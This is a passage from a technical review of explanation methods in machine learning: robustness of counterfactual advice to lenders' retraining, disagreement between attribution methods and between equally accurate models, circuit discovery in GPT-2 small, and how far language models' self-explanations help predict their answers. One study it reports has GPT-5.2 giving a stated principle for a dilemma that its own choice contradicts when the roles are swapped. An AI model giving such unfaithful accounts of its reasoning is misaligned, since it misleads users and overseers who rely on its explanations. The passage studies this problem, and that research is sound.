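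Neither guarantee covers retraining, so APΔS's 11% doesn't contradict its certificate. RNCE's counterfactuals did survive most retraining, though this wasn't guaranteed. Extending the guarantee to cover retraining is hard because two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set APΔS's limit from independently trained networks, the limit on the breast tumour data rose from about 0.0075 to between 0.62 and 0.71, and APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried.

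*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives another guarantee for a given magnitude of model change, so a lender would still have to know in advance how much its model will change.

None of the benchmark's eight kinds of change involves a lasting shift in how the features relate to the outcome, as when a recession makes the same income a worse sign of repayment. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, simulated gradual shifts of this kind and kept updating the model as new data arrived. RobX, the most robust method in the benchmark, did far worse in a simulation where the true boundary slowly rotated. With logistic regression, only 29% of its counterfactuals were still valid at the end. In a milder simulation, all of them were.

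Their method repairs the advice as the model changes. Whenever the model's confidence in a counterfactual falls below 0.6, the method moves it a small step towards recent cases of the desired class, while also pulling it back towards the original input. This kept validity at 95% or more in every simulation. But repaired advice gives applicants a new target, and they may already have worked towards the old one for a year.

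### Sensitivity and stability with the model fixed

Some papers report robustness scores without testing a changed model. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) generates counterfactuals with conformal prediction. This method uses held-out cases to turn a prediction into a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. CONFEX searches for the closest input whose set contains only the desired class.

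Their *sensitivity* score changes the original input *x* to a nearby input *z* and measures how far the counterfactual *c* moves, relative to its distance from *x*:

$$\text{Sensitivity}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{\|c(z)-c(x)\|}{\|c(x)-x\|}\right]$$

Low is good. Their *stability* score samples points around the counterfactual instead, and subtracts the standard deviation of the desired class's probability from its mean:

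$$\text{Stability}=\text{mean}(p_1,\dots,p_K)-\text{sd}(p_1,\dots,p_K)$$

A higher score is better. Despite its name, the score measures whether a counterfactual still works when it is carried out imperfectly. It is the mean probability minus the standard deviation, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 score 0.75 − 0.26 = 0.49, while four probabilities of 0.75 have the same mean but score 0.75.

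Neither score measures whether advice survives retraining. The toy lender tells every rejected applicant with £10,000 of debt to earn £45,000, so a small change in an applicant's income doesn't change the counterfactual. The counterfactual's sensitivity to income is therefore a perfect 0, but its robustness to the five possible multipliers is only 0.6. RobX selects counterfactuals with a score much like CONFEX's stability, and its benchmark results suggest that counterfactuals with high stability often survive retraining, though the drift simulations show that this doesn't always hold.

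The size of the neighbourhood also matters. Bilkhoo and colleagues use a ball with 0.1% of the volume of the feature space. For the California housing data, which has eight features each scaled from 0 to 1, that ball has a radius of about 0.35. The closest counterfactuals for that data were on average only 0.02 from the rejected input, so the ball around one of them usually includes that input. The low stability of these counterfactuals, 0.06, is therefore weak evidence about an applicant who ends up £200 short.

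CONFEX's guarantee concerns the true class of cases in a neighbourhood, so it doesn't cover a future model. It can also fail for counterfactuals, because the search picks inputs where the model's prediction looks certain. Bilkhoo and colleagues checked this with real test cases chosen the same way. With a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the true class 100% of the time for the smallest neighbourhoods but only 69% for neighbourhoods four times as wide.

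### One counterfactual for several models

Equally accurate models can give different attributions for the same case, and can also require different changes from the same applicant. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) looks for a single change that would get the applicant accepted by every model in a set and that stays within the applicant's distance limit. The method, ORPM, starts by weighting every model equally and finds the change within that limit with the best weighted result. It then gives more weight to the models with the worst results for that change, and repeats.

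Jabbari measured the effect of this requirement using German credit data, 24 linear models and a budget of 2. On average, 92.5% of the models would accept an applicant after some change within the budget. For 64.4% of applicants, all 24 models had such a change, and for 57.2% a single change satisfied all 24. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore comes from applicants who can't satisfy the strictest model within the budget, and only 7.2 points come from models that require different changes. With a budget of 5, ORPM found a single change that satisfied all the models for 99.7% of applicants.

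A change that works on a known set of models may not work on others. On reoffending data, a method that sought the smallest change that worked on 12 neural networks succeeded for 92% of people, but none of its changes worked on all of 50 new networks. ORPM's success rate fell only from 92% to 90%. On another credit dataset, with linear models, ORPM's rate fell from 100% to 0%. Working on 50 models at once is a severe test. A change with an independent 95% chance of working on each model would work on all 50 only 8% of the time, so the 0% doesn't mean that the changes failed on most of the new models.

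*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets a minimum for the average probability across an ensemble. This is easier to satisfy than the same minimum for every model, but the average can be high even when one model predicts refusal. If nine models give approval a probability of 0.97 and one gives it 0.3, the average is still 0.90.

Kinjo looks for counterfactuals where no model's prediction can improve without another's getting worse. The *True Improvement Ratio* is the share of these counterfactuals that improve the true outcome, which is known because the data are simulated. In the harder of two simulations, this method scored 0.96 with three models, while a search using only the most accurate model scored 0.635. Kinjo concludes that optimising across several models is "strictly necessary" for robustness, but a search using only a neural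 network scored 1.00 in the same simulation.

### When the new model is right to refuse

Unlike robustness to model change, the True Improvement Ratio measures whether following a counterfactual's advice leads to real improvement. If the advice never made anyone more likely to repay a loan, a more accurate model should no longer give higher scores to applicants who follow it.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to screen software engineers. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The company could advise rejected candidates to earn a degree or increase their GitHub activity. A degree would teach them something, but they could use software to generate daily activity without improving their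 skills.

Suppose 80% of applicants with high activity are qualified, and the company interviews anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. Now suppose that for every applicant who was already active, two more follow the GitHub advice, and only 10% of these newcomers are qualified. The qualified share of active applicants falls to (0.8 + 2 × 0.1)/3, or about 33%, so an accurate new model rejects them, and the advice stops working because people followed it.

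König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if the best possible model, refitted to any mixture of the old data and data from people who followed the advice, still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted. They found that ordinary counterfactuals often fail this test because they can recommend changing a feature that is only a sign of being qualified. Advice restricted to the causes of being qualified stayed valid in a wide range of simulations, but giving such advice requires knowing which features are causes.

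A low robustness score can therefore reflect bad advice that a better model has corrected. The applicant has still lost the time spent following it. Ganesh and colleagues regard the advice as an implicit contract and argue that the lender should do some of the work of keeping it. A lender could train several equally good models and deploy one that honours its earlier advice. If each candidate independently accepts an applicant with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates does is

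$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an applicant's advice has a probability *p* = 0.6 of remaining valid under each of three candidate models, independently, the chance that it remains valid under at least one is 0.94. That figure is for a single applicant, but the lender can deploy only one model for everybody. In their experiments, Ganesh and colleagues therefore chose the candidate under which the most advice remained valid. Choosing from ten candidates raised the share of advice that remained valid, mainly where that share had been moderate, but some applicants' advice still failed.

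Choosing a model this way could also keep a rule that people have learned to game, if dropping the rule would improve accuracy only slightly. A lender could avoid this by deploying the more accurate model and separately honouring the old offer, for a stated period, for the people who received it.

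## Whether other methods and equally good models give the same explanation

A lender that can choose among several equally accurate models may also be able to choose among several reasons for the same refusal. *Multiplicity* is the existence of several different explanations that score equally well. It can arise because analysts use different explanation methods on one model, because equally accurate models rely on different features, or because one kind of analysis allows several defensible settings. (Random variation within a single method comes on top of this: in one setting that *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested, the feature that usually ranked first did so in only 70% of runs.)

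### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the sizes of attributions from different methods are not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of an output. The metrics that Krishna and colleagues built from these interviews therefore compare only rankings and signs. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

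$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(A,B,k)=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings. Sign agreement counts it only if both explanations give it the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. Two other metrics, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the explanations order any set of features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

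Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal:

| Feature | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −4 | −6 |
| Debt | +3 | −1 |
| Savings | −2 | −3 |
| Age | +1 | +0.5 |

With *k* = 3, feature agreement is 1, because income, debt and savings are the top three features in both A and B. Sign agreement is 0.67 and rank agreement is 0.33. Over all four features, the rank correlation is 0.8 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.83. Feature agreement alone would not show that debt counts in the applicant's favour in A and against the applicant in B.

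Feature agreement also has to be compared with chance. Two random rankings of 12 features share 8.3 of their top ten on average, so a high overlap means little when *k* is close to the number of features.

### When methods disagree about one model

Krishna and colleagues applied these metrics to six attribution methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

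A newer credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), shows how much the measured agreement between explanation methods depends on the metric. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) among those eight was only 0.43, which is not significantly different from zero. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

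Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the lender that doubles income and subtracts debt, SHAP gave the rejected applicant −2 for income and +1 for debt, while the gradient is +2 for income and −1 for debt. The two explanations disagree on every sign, so their sign agreement is 0. Both are correct because SHAP describes how the applicant's finances moved the score away from the average, while the gradient describes how the score would change if income or debt rose.

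Sarpong and Commey regard disagreement between methods as informative only when the methods use the same baseline value, the same rule for handling absent features, and the same path or distribution of altered inputs. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. A method that ranks features differently on each run with the same settings has a real fault.

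*GRANITE* (2026) traces the remaining disagreement to how methods replace absent features and how they treat interactions. For example, in the model *a*·*b*, methods can divide credit for the product in different ways. If *b* is fixed at 1, the model reduces to *a* and there is no shared credit to divide. *GRANITE* looks for regions like this, where explanations agree. In its toy example, methods also disagree about a feature that enters the model linearly, because that feature depends on other features.

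### When equally accurate models disagree

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* keeps the type of explanation fixed and changes the model. It trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. It then compared SHAP values only for cases where all five models made the same prediction, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

In 35.4% of the comparisons between models, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the top three features.

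In one example, two models rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. Prior convictions get the most credit (38%) in the explanation for XGBoost, a tree-based model, while age gets the most (42%) in the one for the logistic regression. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations, but the shares it lists give 0.66, which is too high to count as disagreement under its own threshold. So two explanations can be fairly similar by rank correlation and still give a defendant different main reasons.

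The study attributes the disagreement to the type of model. To test this, it trained XGBoost on identical data with different random seeds, and the explanations matched perfectly every time. But XGBoost doesn't sample anything at random at its default settings, which the study used elsewhere, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. Neural networks, where the seed does matter, had an average correlation of 0.552 with each other, hardly more than the 0.509 they had with tree-based models. The study also computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, which could account for part of the gap. With LIME, on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP.

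The frequency of disagreement doesn't depend on its cause, though, and a developer can measure disagreement on a single case by averaging the rank correlation between explanations over all pairs of models. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four other models 89% of the time when the four had an average above 0.7, but only 34% of the time when their average was below 0.5.

### Testing whether the models really differ

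Both explanations can be right in this situation too. Suppose every past customer has the same rating for income as for savings. One model uses only income, another uses only savings, and they make identical predictions for these customers. Each attribution, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is correct for its own model. Changing income alone would confirm this, because only the first model's output would change.

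Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, turn this into an automated check. A *Rashomon set* is a group of models with nearly the same accuracy. Metamorphic testing, which comes from software engineering, checks whether an expected relation holds between several outputs when nobody knows the right answer for any of them. Here is the relation for models that disagree:

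1. Find two models whose explanations of the same input have different top features, *p* for model 1 and *q* for model 2.
2. Shift *p* by a fixed amount and record how far each model's output moves. Do the same with *q*.
3. The pair passes if model 1 responds more than model 2 to *p*, and model 2 responds more than model 1 to *q*.

A second relation covers models with the same top feature. Shifting that feature should move both outputs in the same direction.

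Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for California house prices, all gradient-boosted trees, and 27 tree-based models for wine quality. They tested 50 inputs from each dataset. The bracketed percentages in the table are the share of model pairs to which each relation applied.

| Violations | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
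|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different top features, responses don't match | 76% (10%) | 72% (3%) | 66% (12%) | too few pairs |
| Same top feature, outputs move in opposite directions | 1% (90%) | 2% (97%) | 14% (88%) | 14% (100%) |

The 76% is out of about 600 of the 6,000 comparisons on the housing data, and the 72% is out of about 180. SHAP explanations therefore differed without matching responses in fewer than 8% of all comparisons. But where the top features differed, the difference carried almost no information, because both rates are close to the 75% expected if each of the two conditions in step 3 independently had an even chance of holding.

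Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences often come from the explainer and not from the models. They also caution that a violation does not necessarily mean the explainer failed. For example, suppose shifting *p* and *q* moves model 1 by 5 and 4, and model 2 by 3 and 3.5. Explanations that rank *p* first for model 1 and *q* first for model 2 are both right, but the pair still fails because model 1 responds more than model 2 to both features. (The paper's description of its score can also be read as comparing the two features within each model, in which case this pair would pass.) SHAP can also fail because it assigns little importance to a feature near its average value, even if the model is very sensitive to that feature.

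LIME's near-perfect agreement is just as hard to interpret. On the wine data, it gave all 27 models the same top feature for almost every input. That feature may dominate, or LIME's linear approximation may hide differences between the models. Models that shared a top feature could still behave differently, since shifting that feature moved the outputs of 14% of the pairs in opposite directions.

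### Circuits and how researchers score them

Attributions and counterfactuals describe a model from the outside. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's internal parts said to carry out one behaviour. In a language model, the parts are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks called MLPs, which process each word position separately. An edge carries one part's output to another. GPT-2 small, the model in most of these studies, has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and, by one count, 32,491 edges.

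The most studied behaviour is indirect object identification. The model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers look for the edges responsible by replacing internal signals with those from a different prompt and checking how the answer changes. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement.

To score a circuit's fidelity, they keep its signals intact and replace those from the rest of the network, which is called *ablation*. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, use

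$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the alternative, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If the margins are 3 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and −1 with everything replaced, the fidelity is 3/4. The replacement signals serve as the baseline value and raise the same difficulty. They can be zeros, averages or signals from another prompt, and the choice can change which circuit scores best.

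The usual measure of agreement between two circuits, *A* and *B*, is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of ten edges that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the data change slightly. For three language models and three tasks, they drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each. The average Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8, or about 89% of edges shared, for calling a circuit stable. Part of the variation arises because an edge's effect differs between prompts. Even when they calculated this effect exactly, its standard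 deviation across prompts was often about half its average.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared just 3 edges, an index of 0.086. The circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts, so fidelity gives almost no reason to prefer either, and this is a clear case of multiplicity. The lowest index highlighted in the paper, 0.071, is not a clear case. It comes from indirect object identification, where the circuits had at most 12 edges and differed from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so these are mostly failed explanations that happen to differ.

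Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or a better search might remove, from *non-identifiability*, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Their experiment measures only instability, so such variation does not prove that the data are compatible with several circuits.

### Different defensible settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. The question matters for the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect object identification. It varies seven analysis choices in combination, including how to search for the circuit, what to replace signals with, and how to score the result. Every option comes from a published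 implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is small, medium or large. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, which described 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, which described 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. When every analyst had to use the same score, the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

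Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still gave different layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The method therefore picks layers more consistently than chance, but two analysts with circuits of the same size could still name different ones.

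Differences in circuit size also distort the study's figure for overlap. The median pair of circuits has a Jaccard index of 0.04, which would suggest almost entirely different mechanisms if the circuits were similar in size. But they range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and by the study's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of the pairs. The index for those pairs could not exceed 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

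To test whether circuits with different edges do the same job, Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015, so the circuits are not interchangeable. Many of them also do not work, since accuracy at the smallest size was 51% on a task where guessing between the two names would give 50%. The study shows that an analyst can follow accepted practice and get a very different result, but many of the results are too poor to count as rival explanations.

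### When fidelity prefers the worse circuit

Disagreement would matter less if fidelity scores reliably identified the better of two circuits, because an analyst could keep the higher-scoring one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using pairs of circuits of equal size.

They ran four automatic search methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models. They scored each circuit's fidelity on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for three of the tasks meant the same answer as the full model. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the higher fidelity score does worse on the second test.

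When signals from other prompts were used as replacements, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. In those pairs, the preferred circuit did only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. One prompt in a hundred accounts for one point, so some of these reversals are probably noise. Results were worse with other replacements. When Geng and colleagues made random edits to a published circuit for the task about years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs with signals from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the preferred circuit did 26 points worse on average. The behavioural test always used signals from other prompts, so it may favour scores that use the same replacement.

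Geng and colleagues blame the replacements. A circuit still receives signals from outside it, and when those signals are artificial, it can score well because it handles them well rather than because it reproduces the model's normal computation. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals. This reversed the ranking on both sets in 96 pairs. They allowed up to 50 combinations of signals per pair, which gave the search many chances to succeed, but in 60 pairs, restoring signals to about 5% of the possible destinations was enough. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it would not have computed, so the procedure helps diagnose the problem but does not provide a better score.

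A correct circuit has to match the model's answers and use the same mechanism, but a circuit could pass the behavioural test with a different mechanism. A reversal therefore shows that the score favoured the circuit that behaves less like the model, though that circuit is not always the one with the wrong parts.

### What the benchmarks measure

*MIB* removes some of the analyst's freedom. It fixes the replacement prompt for every input and measures fidelity at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so nobody can pick the most flattering size. With *C*ₖ for a circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges, its two scores are

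$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's in either direction, so 0 is best. If fidelity were 0.8 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.2 for the other half, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0.2. The two metrics differ because some parts of a network make its answers worse. Leaving those parts out improves CPR, but an explanation of what the model does should include them.

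On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the circuits found by five methods have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. This is good evidence that all five methods beat chance, but it does not show whether they found the same circuit, because CMD does not compare the methods' circuits with one another.

CircuitKIT, a software library, adds that comparison. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its six checks:

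- fidelity when the rest of the network receives signals from an altered prompt
- fidelity when the rest of the network is removed or set to averages
- overlap between circuits from different samples of the data
- whether fidelity survives rewording and other changes to the prompts
- improvement over random circuits of the same size
- performance on a related task.

They ran six search methods on GPT-2 small and compared the results with the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. CD-T scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two fidelity checks, but its 15 highest-scoring components included none of those heads. EAP-IG scored 1.00 and 0.70 and recovered 60% of the heads. The fidelity scores alone would not have revealed that the circuits were so different. The comparison can't settle which circuit is right, because the published list of heads is itself an explanation and most of CD-T's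 highest-scoring components were MLPs, which that list does not cover.

Overlap scores from different studies are not directly comparable either. CircuitKIT reports an average Jaccard index of 0.80 for EAP-IG's circuits across three random seeds on this task, while Méloux and colleagues report 0.561. But CircuitKIT compared whole heads and MLPs, of which there are only 156, and Méloux and colleagues compared edges.

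### What agreement can show

Many analysts treat agreement as a sign that an explanation is right. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing attributions visually, presents agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical indicator of robustness.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that an explanation is correct when the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two methods identifies a model's most important feature 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four others at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right feature 36% of the time and on a wrong one 4% of the time, so they are right in 90% of the cases where they agree. If the second method always repeats the first one's mistakes, they are right in only 60% of those cases, the same as the first method alone.

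TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are close to that second case, because both compute Shapley values. If they agree, KernelSHAP has probably drawn enough samples, but a poor choice of reference data would distort both results. LIME is more independent, though it also relies on altered inputs that may be off-distribution. Methods from different families can also share an assumption. For example, gradient × input and SHAP with a baseline of 0 both assign zero attribution to a feature whose value is 0, however much weight the model puts on it.

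The same thing happens with circuits. Geng and colleagues scored the circuits from their automatic searches with three different formulas, and in 8.5% of comparisons on the pretrained models, all three gave the better score to the circuit that behaved less like the model. The formulas use the same runs with the same replacement signals, so anything that distorts those runs can affect all three.

Agreement among methods with different assumptions shows that a result does not depend on any one of those assumptions. Agreement among models, by contrast, is evidence about the data. If income gets the most credit for a refusal in all of five models, it is likely to be a strong predictor in the lending data. But only one of those models made the decision, and the applicant would have to query that model to find out whether a higher income would have changed it.

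## Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

An applicant who cannot query the lender's model has to predict its answers from the explanation. *Simulatability* is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well they can predict its outputs on altered versions of the input the model explained. Below, a *related question* means any such altered input, whether or not the alteration changes the model's answer.

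A model can score well on simulatability even if its policy is poor. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses all prompts containing the word "bomb" and no others. If the explanation is accurate, anyone who reads it can predict that the model will refuse to discuss bath bombs. Simulatability exposes explanations that convince readers but don't improve their predictions of the model, or even make them worse.

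Language models can easily produce explanations that sound reasonable whether or not they are true. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates an explanation the same way it generated the answer, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to describe what led to the answer. Most fidelity formulas can't test a written explanation because they require a number for each feature, which a paragraph doesn't give.

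In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women traded places, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

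### Measuring what the explanation adds

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulatability to language models' explanations of their own answers. It told people to infer the model's answer to a related question from the explanation, and to use their own knowledge only for what the explanation did not cover. Their accuracy depends on both what they learned from the explanation and what they could have guessed without it.

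Mayne and colleagues therefore measure accuracy twice:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a patient's description and predicts whether the patient has heart disease.
2. The tester picks a related question, which here is another real record from the same dataset that usually differs in one or two features.
3. A *simulator*, usually another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the related question. It predicts how the model will answer the related question.
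4. The simulator predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The tester puts the related question to the model and scores both predictions.

Their metric, *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG), divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

With explanations, the simulators' accuracy for GPT-5.2 rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, so the NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means no benefit, and a negative value means that the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by the possible gain magnifies small differences when the simulators are already accurate. A 5-point gain is an NSG of 10% from a starting accuracy of 50%, but 50% from a starting accuracy of 90%.

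The choice of related questions matters too. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving both weights, and the related question compares a pea with a dollar bill. The simulator then has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues use real records that differ only slightly from the original to avoid this problem, and to avoid the strange inputs that random edits produce. (Selbæk and Hammer's fixed formula can replace the simulator when the explanation is a set of curves, but it can't read prose.)

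### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, using five simulators. Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The small Gemma 3 4B scored highest, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%. The average NSG was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%.

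For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly. The paper calls these explanations highly misleading, but the count includes cases that the simulators would have got wrong anyway. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A simulator that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would reach an NSG of only 78%, compared with the measured 36%.

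The gain depends on the simulator. The last two columns of this table show how often each one predicted a change when the model had kept its answer:

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
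| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without explanations as Gemma 3 27B did with them. The weaker simulators predicted far too many changes, and an explanation could correct this without containing anything true about the model's criteria. Suppose a model keeps its answer on 80 of 100 related questions. A simulator that wrongly predicts a change for 28 of those 80, and correctly predicts 10 of the 20 real changes, is right 62 times. If it then reads "nothing would change my answer" and predicts no changes, it is right 80 times. The explanation is false, since 20 answers do change, but its NSG is 18/38, or 47%.

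Mayne and colleagues control for this well by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer. The replacements should correct the same bias, but they can't draw on knowledge of the model that the simulator is predicting.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
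| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, but the other model's provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG amounts to roughly 5 to 12 extra correct predictions per 1,000. This advantage is a lower limit on what the explanations reveal about the model. If two models both rely on age, either one's explanation can correctly convey this to the simulator, so it doesn't count toward the advantage.

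Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of *privileged access*, a model's ability to report information about its own workings that an outside observer can't reliably get from its behaviour. Some of the advantage could come from reasoning the model wrote before answering. The Gemma models wrote no such reasoning and still had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest.

### Why a later study found no gain

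In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported a similar test on behaviour that was harder to explain. They sampled 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. A second language model looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the two parameters to a and b reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

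The simulator reads the conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. Across five simulators, explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve predictions over the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen models on explanations based on the results of such edits. The resulting explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations confidently named specific changes that often had no effect.

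Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the tasks differ. A description of a patient lists only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones applies to most similar patients. In an open conversation, the cause of the model's behaviour could be any phrase in the prompt. The August study also selected for unexpected behaviour, which makes the obvious reason more likely to be wrong. The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict, because Qwen3-8B was in both studies and had an NSG of 29% in the earlier one.

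Two differences in design could add to this. When simulators weren't given the explanation, those in the August study could still read the model's whole response, which may already contain its reasoning, while those in the earlier study saw only its answer. Qwen3-8B also reasoned before answering in the earlier study but not in the August one. The positive result is therefore the better guide for routine decisions based on a few known features, while the negative result is the better guide for investigating strange mistakes.

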